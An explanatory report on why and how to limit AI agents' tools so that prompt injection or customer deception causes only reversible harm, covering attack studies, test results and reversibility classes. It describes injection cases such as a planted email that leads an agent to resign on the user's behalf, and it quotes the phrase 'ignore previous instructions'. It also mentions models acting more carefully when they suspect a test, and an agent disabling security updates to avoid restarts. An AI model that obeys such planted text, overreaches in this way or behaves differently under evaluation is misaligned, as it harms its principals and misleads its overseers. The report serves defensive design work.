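# Limiting AI agents so that successful manipulation causes only reversible harm

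## Agents, tool calls and the case for limiting what manipulation can do

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it. Whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. It makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and continues until it has finished the task or needs a person. This description follows *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which gives the example of an agent that turns photographs of receipts into an expense claim. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf, and with whose authority, it acts.

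Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its principal, and some of them want things the principal would refuse. Manipulation means using text the agent reads to get it to take an action its principal would not have authorised. Developers train their models to resist manipulation, but it still sometimes works. The harm then depends on what the agent can do, such as whether it can pay out ten dollars or ten thousand, and on whether anyone can reverse the action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

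### A shop's support agent

For example, a shop might run a support agent that customers write to by chat and email. The shop is the agent's principal. The agent has five tools, and each request it makes to use one is a tool call.

| Tool call | What the model fills in | What the shop's software then does |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | A conversation or mailbox | Returns the customer's text and attachments |
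| Look up an order | An order number | Returns the items, prices, address and payment details |
| Edit a record | A customer or order, a field, a new value | Overwrites that field in the database |
| Issue a refund | An order, an amount, a destination | Sends the money |
| Send an email | An address, a text, any attachments | Sends it in the shop's name |

Agents in real deployments have more tools. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with dishonest customers in a simulated shop with 33 tools. Its agent can also issue store credit, send password-reset links and transfer a conversation to a human colleague.

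Suppose a customer writes that a speaker arrived broken. The shop's software assembles a context, which is all the text the model will receive: the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, here the order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own", so the shop's software extracts the order number, queries the database, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may then request a refund, which the software handles in the same way. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another request.

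So ordinary code can block an action after the model requests it and before it runs. The model receives only a tool's description and results, never the code behind it. Some tools run elsewhere, though. Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and the customer's software usually receives notice of such a call only after it has run. A shop that wants to check every call itself has to run the tools itself.

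### One stream of text

A chat window shows separate speakers, but the model's input is not divided in the same way. *Messages and Special Tokens*, part of a course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains that the software joins all the messages into a single prompt, which the model reads in full each time. Special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The shop's rule that refunds go to the original card and a stranger's claim that a manager has waived it both reach the model as parts of one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

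Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, an outsider types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the outsider's text is added, so the database can never interpret that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they only ever predict the "next token". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a parser can tell code from data in SQL because SQL has a grammar, while natural language has no grammar that would allow this. The paper concludes that the separation has to come from outside the model.

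The markers still carry information, and developers train models to rank the principal's instructions above text that a tool returns. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models distinguish these roles internally. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. When text written by real users was then labelled as tool output, the probes still scored it between 76 and 88 percent "user" in four open models. The score also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the planted command scored lowest as user text to 70 percent where it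 scored highest. The probed models were of moderate size, and larger ones may distinguish the roles better.

### Three causes of a bad action

If the shop's agent has sent $130 to somebody who had no right to it, the customer may have talked it into the payment. In one *TACT-Bench* scenario, a customer returns a speaker that was a gift and asks for the value as a new gift card, sent to an email address the shop has never seen. The shop's policy forbids this without prior approval, but allows a refund to the gift card already on file. The simulated customer does not know the policy and keeps changing the pretext as the agent refuses. An earlier paper, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), studied customers who exploit refund and cancellation rules for their own gain. Such cases are awkward because customers have every right to ask for things,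 and an agent that ignored their requests would be safe but useless.

Prompt injection is manipulation by instructions placed in content the agent processes, such as a web page or an email. The author of those instructions is typically not part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a third party who misleads the model. In one example, a user asks an agent to answer the night's emails, and one of them leads it to send the user's bank statements to a stranger. At the shop, the instruction might be in a product review or an attached document. The agent has no need to obey anything in a review, so the shop would lose nothing if the model could reliably ignore instructions there. Email is harder to classify, since a customer's email is both a turn in the conversation and outside content.

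The remaining cause is the agent's own mistake, with no adversary involved. Anthropic treats misreading the user's intent as a separate risk from attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a system running and which disables security updates to avoid restarts. The shop's agent might refund the wrong customer when two have the same surname.

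Accidents are good evidence about recovery. If an agent deletes a shop's order table by mistake, the shop needs the same backup as it would if a fraudster had persuaded the agent to delete it, so the incident shows whether the backup works. It does not show how easily agents are manipulated. Accidents also probably make recovery look somewhat easier than it would be after an attack, because mistakes happen at random, while an attacker can choose the action that is hardest to undo and exploit the result before anyone notices.

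### OpenAI's argument from customer service

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, March 2026) describes how attacks on AI agents have changed. Early on, an attacker could plant a plain instruction in a Wikipedia article, and a model that visited the page would often follow it. As models got better at ignoring these instructions, attackers turned to social engineering, the pretexts that con artists use on staff. The post reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a restructuring, but alongside ordinary action items it assures the reader's AI assistant that the assistant is fully authorised to submit an employee's details to an external service. The attack worked half the time in tests where the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

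A filter has little evidence for judging whether incoming text is malicious, a task Shadwell and Spânu compare to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. They therefore advise designers to constrain the impact of manipulation "even if it succeeds". Their example is a human customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer sets rules but expects that customers will sometimes mislead the worker, perhaps by claiming that a refund never arrived, so fixed systems around the worker cap the refunds a customer can receive and flag likely phishing emails. Shadwell and Spânu advise developers to ask what controls should apply to a human in the same position, and to build those.

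People whose job is to answer strangers do get fooled. *Entries Tagged "fraud"*, a page on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, includes a November 2026 case from luxury hotels. Attackers used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox, copied genuine refund requests and got fraudulent ones approved. Schneier comments that warnings about clicking on links cannot work when the job is answering strangers' emails.

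In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) argue that a drive-through worker won't hand over the cash drawer on request because of instinct, social norms, workplace procedure and a reflex to stop when something feels off. A shop can give an AI agent procedures, such as approvals, limits and a manager to escalate to, but the other defenses are harder to supply. Schneier and Raghavan judged the models of early 2026 far more gullible than people. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it adds that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. Limits are justified in either case, but how strict they should be depends on how often the agent is fooled. A refund cap that suits a clerk who is fooled once a month may be much too high for software that holds hundreds of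 conversations at once. OpenAI says that systems built on this principle are effective, but gives no figures.

OpenAI decides where to limit agents using source-sink analysis, a method from security engineering. An attack needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sinks include sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool. Following a link can be dangerous because the web address can carry data to the site's owner. To limit this risk in ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a mechanism called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

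The shop cannot close its sources, because the agent's job is to read strangers' messages. It can do a lot to limit the sinks, and the risk of a call depends as much on its arguments as on the tool. Emailing the address on the order carries a different risk from sending the same email to an address that a customer supplied a minute ago. Lecture slides from UT Austin that build on OpenAI's framing add that an accident, such as a stale file, can also control the source. A limit on the sink still applies in that case.

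### The thesis in premises

The argument for limiting agents comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some manipulation will succeed.
2. The harm a manipulated agent can do has a bound, which is its action space: all the tool calls it can make succeed, given its tools, credentials and network access.
3. Code that the model cannot persuade can limit the action space.
4. Designers should therefore remove irreversible actions, delay them or put a gate in front of them.

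The first premise requires only a success rate above zero, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

David C states the second premise as a worst-case assumption that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The premise is nearly true by definition, but an attacker may be able to do more than the list of tools suggests. The agent replies without using a tool, and a reply can disclose another customer's address just as an email can. Other systems may also act on the agent's output. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises one minor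 tool can then alter contracts and approve payments. An account of what the agent can do therefore has to include whatever its output triggers without a further check.

The argument depends most on the third premise, and *TACT-Bench* includes an example that illustrates what it requires. The model reads a description of the password-reset tool that restricts which addresses may receive a link. However, the tool's code checks only that the customer exists, then sends the link to any address in the request. The restriction therefore works only if the model follows it, and someone with a convincing enough story can persuade the model not to. One more line of code, comparing the address with those on file, would enforce the restriction regardless of what the model is persuaded to do.

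But code can enforce only what it can check. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a guard made of fixed rules that examined each call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results. It cut the average failure rate across six models from 39 to 31 percent. Some of the remaining failures involved no forbidden action, because the measure also counts agents that never complete the customer's legitimate request. The guard can also miss violations that show up only in the dialogue. For example, a rule can limit refunds to $50 and to the original card, but it can't check whether the speaker really arrived broken, so some dishonest customers will still get $50.

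The conclusion also depends on a judgement that is not in the first three premises, that a shop can tolerate occasional errors it is able to put right but should not run the same risk with effects that nobody can undo or compensate for. Acting on this judgement has drawbacks. Without a refund tool, staff must issue the refunds; a delay keeps honest customers waiting; a gate needs somebody to watch it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors would accept greater drawbacks than OpenAI seems to. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which might leave the shop's agent able to do little more than look up orders.

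## Can manipulation of AI agents be eliminated?

Security researchers have long argued that some manipulation will always succeed, which is the first premise of the case for limiting agents. By 2026 there was serious evidence against this. Developers had greatly reduced the success rate of prompt injection, and the rate was zero in one outside test of three Claude models. The premise now depends on whether such results hold against attackers who keep trying and extend to customers who lie.

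### Instructions and data

SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. David C expects no such decline for prompt injection, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

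Filters on incoming text don't eliminate manipulation, because an attacker can reword a blocked phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Marking outside text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, makes attacks harder, but David C warns against any product that is supposed to stop them altogether.

The lack of a built-in boundary between instructions and data is a good reason to expect no guarantee against manipulation, but it doesn't determine how often manipulation will succeed. People have no parser separating the two either, yet a competent clerk won't obey an order printed on a returned parcel. A model might learn the same distinction well enough that it almost never fails. David C writes only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

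### What an impossibility proof can establish

One impossibility result takes only a few lines. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a probability above zero. A tool call is a finite string of tokens, so its probability, which is the product of theirs, is also above zero. An agent that samples from the full distribution can therefore produce any tool call in response to any input, including a refund its principal has forbidden.

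The proof is sound but matters very little in practice. The probability might be one in a trillion trillion, and it is above zero even when nobody is attacking. Software that discards very unlikely tokens before sampling can make it exactly zero. A stronger theorem might show that every model of some kind can be defeated by some text. An attacker would still have to find that text, and the theorem might not establish whether the search would take a minute or a century. The theorem would also cover only the model, and a shop's agent with no refund tool can't issue a refund, whatever the model outputs.

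An agent cannot reliably tell a lie from the truth when both come with the same evidence. Suppose two customers report a broken speaker in the same words, with equally convincing photographs and similar order histories, and one of them is lying. The agent has the same evidence in both cases, so it pays each customer with the same probability *q*. It wrongly pays the liar with probability *q* and wrongly refuses the honest customer with probability 1 − *q*. These error rates add up to one, so no improvement in the model can bring both to zero. The shop would need more evidence, such as the returned speaker.

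This result applies only where honest and dishonest requests look alike. It doesn't cover a command hidden in a product review, which a model can ignore without harming honest customers.

### Persuasion by conversation

In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend experiment had a Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In Slack messages, staff talked the model into giving them discount codes and even some free goods. They did this by asking and arguing, as any customer may, and didn't need to hide instructions in a document.

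Project Vend is weak evidence about current agents because its model is several generations old and its customers were AI company staff who enjoyed testing it. Much of the problem was probably fixable, since a shopkeeper that knows what it paid for an item can tell that a discount will lose money. The false claim about a broken speaker is harder to guard against because the conversation doesn't contain the fact needed to check it.

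Some failures remained in *TACT-Bench* even with a guard of fixed rules in place, which suggests that the problem has persisted since Project Vend. A shop can therefore infer little from a low score on hidden commands about how its agent will handle a persistent liar.

### Attackers who adapt

A developer usually has to release a defence before attackers can study it. The 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, named for this order, argues that researchers should test a defence with attacks designed to defeat it. Testing with a fixed list of older attacks mostly shows whether the developer has seen them before.

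OpenAI has built such an attacker to test Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that worked. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and can repeat the cycle several times before settling on a final version.

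In one attack found this way, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. The automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

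Defenders can search for attacks too. The attacker OpenAI uses for testing can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and the company can spend far more computing power than most criminals, so it may well find many attacks first. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was more sceptical. He told Beatrice Nolan (2025), for *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that this kind of testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. He wanted clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

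OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the commonly used robustness evaluations had become too easy for the company's latest models, so it trained a stronger automated attacker. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of attack scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red* (2026). A model that withstands human testers may therefore have faced a fairly weak attacker.

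### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The best evidence against the premise comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned to test coding agents in July 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them hidden from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

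The testers ran three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each product has one mode in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions and another in which the agent acts without review. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Mode | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode (reviewed) | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
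| The same three models | No review | 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review (reviewed) | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access (no review) | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all attacks even without a reviewer, so the test shows little about how much auto mode helps them. Auto mode stopped at most two attacks on them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, review cut the attack success rate by more than two thirds.

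Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it to support a product decision, but disclosed several limits. The attacks had been tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so no model in the comparison faced attacks designed for it. This could have favoured either company. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist whatever fooled Opus 4.7, or attacks tuned on one Claude model may work better on other Claude models. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the evaluation.

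A sample with no successes doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 720 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰. That chance is above 5 percent when *p* is below about 0.4 percent, so the result for each Claude model is compatible with any rate up to roughly one in 240.

The runs may not be independent, however, because a model that ignores an email once will probably ignore it the next nine times. If all ten runs of a scenario always go the same way, Trajectory Labs made only 72 independent observations per model, and the same calculation with 72 in place of 720 allows a rate of up to about 4 percent. The correct limit is probably between these two. Both limits also assume that future attacks resemble the 72 in the test, but a determined attacker would try different ones.

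Simon Willison, a software developer who has followed prompt injection for years, wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any reviewer could catch a harmful software package that an agent installs as part of an ordinary-looking setup.

Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that led Opus 5 in auto mode to run harmful code. Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a variant worked in three and four of five. With so few runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent, but not with one near 0.4 percent.

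Whether Rehberger's attack counts as prompt injection is debatable. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's objection that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The attacker had instead arranged the agent's surroundings so that a normal step caused harm. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a clearer case, in which prompt injections spread across a software library's source code got Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in auto-review to run an attacker's code. The models targeted included Sonnet 5, one of the three with no failures in the Trajectory Labs test.

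### Results for other models

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In the August 2026 update for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI distinguished direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, which arrive through a tool. Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of the direct attacks and 3.77 percent of the indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported from the card for its successor, GPT-6 Sol, that the new model resisted 97.13 percent of indirect attacks, a failure rate of 2.87 percent. If the two sets of attacks were comparable, this was a modest improvement.

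Anthropic's results vary more with the setting. According to VentureBeat, the company's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. With safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attack worked in any of 129 test environments. Attacks on the older Sonnet 4.6 had succeeded 50.7 percent of the time without safeguards. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

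The trend is clearly downward, though newer models are not better in every respect. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, recounts from the November card that OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance while preparing GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, and adjusted which requests the model refuses. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get content that the developer forbids, so this is only indirect evidence about manipulated agents. According to the same card, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is in use.

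### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people or try a thousand wordings on one agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three success rates from the Trajectory Labs evaluation and to a much lower hypothetical rate.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
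|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (hypothetical) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.09% (Claude models without review) | 0.9% | 9% | 59% |
| 0.4% (upper limit if 720 runs are independent) | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with review) | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts to manipulate an agent are not independent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported how often attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded over repeated attempts when the model was operating a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8 percent at the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, the rate would pass 78.6 percent by the eighth and reach almost 100 percent by the 200th. Evidently some attacks worked early, while others kept failing however often the testers repeated them. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1 percent. In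 a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

The formula can therefore exaggerate what an attacker gains by repeating one failed idea. It can also understate the danger, because an average doesn't show which attacks work. If both successes against the unreviewed Claude models came from a single scenario, that scenario worked in 2 of its 30 runs, or about 7 percent. An attacker who discovered this would drop the other 71 scenarios. Attackers can also reuse a working attack against everyone who runs the same agent, until the developer fixes the weakness.

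Defenders can respond before an attack succeeds, whereas the calculation assumes that an attacker can fail 999 times without consequences. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. A shop could then block an account after several suspicious requests. This works less well against an attacker who spreads the attempts over a thousand shops, because each shop sees only one.

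"Unavoidable" is therefore too strong if it means that every agent will be fooled, or that the rate of successful injection can't keep falling. The evidence supports a rate that is low for the best-defended agents, uncertain because attackers choose their methods after the test, and high enough to matter over many attempts. The rate may be much higher for lies the agent can't check. How serious this is depends on how much harm one success can do. At a success rate of 0.09 percent, a thousand attempts produce 0.9 successes on average. If a limit holds each success to a $50 refund, the shop should expect to lose about $45. If a single success can expose the whole customer database, the shop faces a 59 percent chance of a loss it can't reverse.

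## What makes an agent's action reversible

Before an agent acts, its designer has to distinguish mistakes a shop can correct, such as a wrongly paid $50 refund, from those it can't, such as an exposed customer database. An undo button is a poor test of reversibility because it may restore an old record but can't make a stranger forget what the record contained. Researchers in planning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose sequences of actions, use an exact definition, but it doesn't account for what the stranger has learned.

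### Reversibility in planning theory

A planner describes the world as a set of facts that are each true or false. In STRIPS, a standard planning language, an action removes some facts and adds others. If *s* is the state before an action *a*, the state afterwards is

*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

where del(*a*) contains the facts the action removes and add(*a*) the facts it adds. The action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads from *a*[*s*] back to *s*. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, study a stricter property called uniform reversibility. It requires a single sequence, the reverse plan, to work for every state in a chosen set where the action is possible.

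Whether an action is reversible depends on which starting states are in the set. Suppose the shop's agent changes the delivery address on an order to 5 Mill Lane. If the old address could have been either 12 High Street or 80 Station Road, the order looks the same after the edit either way, so no single reverse plan can restore the correct address in both cases. If the set contains only the High Street case, the reverse plan is to type in 12 High Street. To reverse an overwrite, the shop therefore needs a record of what was there before.

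Real actions can also have several possible outcomes, and reversing them has a cost. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) address both in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*. They call an action weakly reversible if every outcome has some route back to the original state that may succeed, and strongly reversible if a policy guarantees the return. They then ask whether the cost of the route fits within a budget *k*.

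In an example from Canonaco and colleagues, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to a cart at a cost of 1, even if the item becomes unavailable during the attempt. To undo an order before the item ships, the agent has to cancel it, search for the item again and put it back in the cart, for a total cost of 3. After the item ships, the agent has to return it at a cost of 10 instead of canceling at a cost of 1, so the total is 12. Both totals are best cases. The item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it again, so the cost of guaranteed recovery has no upper bound. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action whose recovery cost has no acceptable upper bound. Under attack, the upper bound is more useful than the best case because an attacker can choose the moment when recovery costs the most.

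### Resets and reachability

Robots that learn by trial and error can take actions they cannot undo, such as knocking an object off a table, and then have to wait for somebody to put it back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do the task and a second to return to the starting position. Before each action, the software checked the second policy's estimate of how well it could recover. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the software blocked the action and the second policy took over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent without adding steps to the task.

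A learned estimate of reversibility can be wrong, and no policy can recover from an irreversible state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varied how much of a simulated environment was irreversible across eight manipulation domains. As that share grew, the performance of methods that learn without manual resets collapsed.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general penalty that would discourage needless damage. A simple candidate checks whether the agent can still get back to an earlier state. The penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states:

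*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is a baseline state, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, *S* is the set of all states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can reach state *x* from *s*. Each additional vase the agent breaks puts more states out of reach and raises the penalty.

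Krakovna and colleagues also showed that preserving the starting state can do harm. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with that goal took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. A shop that restored its whole database to that morning's version would make a similar mistake, because it would erase every order placed since.

### Five classes for tool calls

Planning theory could represent a leak as a fact that no action removes, such as "the stranger knows the address". A shop's database contains no such fact, so it can look fully restored even after a leak. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore includes outside observers in its definition of reversibility. It sorts tool calls into five classes and suggests a default policy for each.

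| Class | Name | Test | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The principal can put the prior state back exactly, and no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches a state the principal accepts, at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
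| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical objects | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

A person can still authorise an R4 call explicitly. Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three conditions:

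1. Somebody recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. The principal can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might meet the first condition and neither of the others.

Each call takes the class of its worst effect, and a call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. An organisation can lower a call's class if it documents a reason, such as saving a copy first. If the copy fails, the original class applies. Disclosure always stays in R4. These rules assume that the tool works as requested. The classifier does not make the backups itself.

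### How circumstances change the class

The same edit to a delivery address can fall into different classes. It is R1 as long as the database holds the old address, the shop's staff can restore it, and the parcel is still on the shelf. It is R3 if the shop needs somebody else's help to recover the old address, either because only the company that hosts the database can retrieve it or because nobody saved it and the shop has to ask the customer.

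After the courier collects the parcel, the shop can still correct the address field, but this no longer changes where the parcel goes. The edit may then be R2, if the shop can send a replacement at a known cost, even though the tool and its arguments are the same as before. An action is therefore restorable only within an undo window, the time during which the principal can still cancel or restore it.

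Staff may have changed a record since the agent acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi found in recovery experiments that restoring an old copy can erase a colleague's later work, so returning to the exact starting state can be the wrong goal even when it is possible.

### Two other schemes

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) scores the reversibility of each planned action from 0 to 1. A person first describes how each tool can be undone. A tool scores *w*, the person's confidence in that description, if it has an exact inverse or if its effect is reversible under a condition that currently holds. If the agent can only compensate for the effect, the tool scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* represents something like a cancellation fee. Tools that use up something irreplaceable or have an external side effect score zero. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks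 anything below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a compensable action with a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.20 scores 0.76 and is blocked.

In one analysis, the 979 plans that POLAR approved had only four different scores, so the scale worked much like another set of classes.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with six models in three domains. Average task reward improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the retail domain, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returns, exchanges and order cancellations, which customers may be entitled to request. The retail reward of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gains elsewhere may have little to do with reversibility. For one model on airline tasks, a version of POLAR that recognised no usable way to undo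 an action, and so blocked almost every change, raised the reward by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the blocks prevented.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study users who change their instructions while an agent is working, rather than manipulation. They classify actions as idempotent (no change to the outside world), reversible, compensable or irreversible. They argue that the difficulty of undoing a compensable action comes from the action space, so no better algorithm can remove it once the agent has acted. The same holds for a manipulated agent. A better model may send the wrong email less often, but it can't recall one that has arrived. To make actions easier to undo, designers have to change the tools.

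### Hard cases

If an agent publishes a post and deletes it a minute later, the page is restored, but anyone who read the post still knows what it said. The shop has to classify the call before it runs, when it can't know whether anyone will read the post, so publishing belongs in R4. Deleting an old post that customers have already read is a separate action, which the shop may be able to reverse with a saved copy.

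Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as R4. Each classification fits some emails. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date if the customer reads it in time, but it can't undo the disclosure of an attached customer list. R4 is the safer default for an agent under attack, because the attacker may have chosen the email's contents.

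The schemes also differ on refunds. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, and POLAR classifies retail returns as external side effects that it must block. But money, unlike a secret, can be replaced. A shop that pays a liar $50 may never recover it, but it can replace the money from its own funds, and it knew the maximum loss in advance. A capped refund is therefore compensable in the sense relevant here, provided that the shop itself bears the loss. Without a cap, the loss has no known limit and the refund is no longer compensable.

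Passwords show why access needs separate treatment. Suppose a shop's agent sends a reset link to an impostor, who changes the password and locks the customer out. The shop can restore the customer's access within minutes of learning what happened, but by then the impostor may have read the customer's home address or placed orders. Waghmare and Sufi put credential changes in R3, which seems right for the lockout alone. If the impostor also reads private data, that disclosure is R4.

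Leaking a home address is the clearest example of an irreversible action. The shop can apologise, pay damages or ask the recipient to delete the message, but none of these makes the address private again. The shop also cannot reliably limit the harm, which depends on who has the address and why they wanted it.

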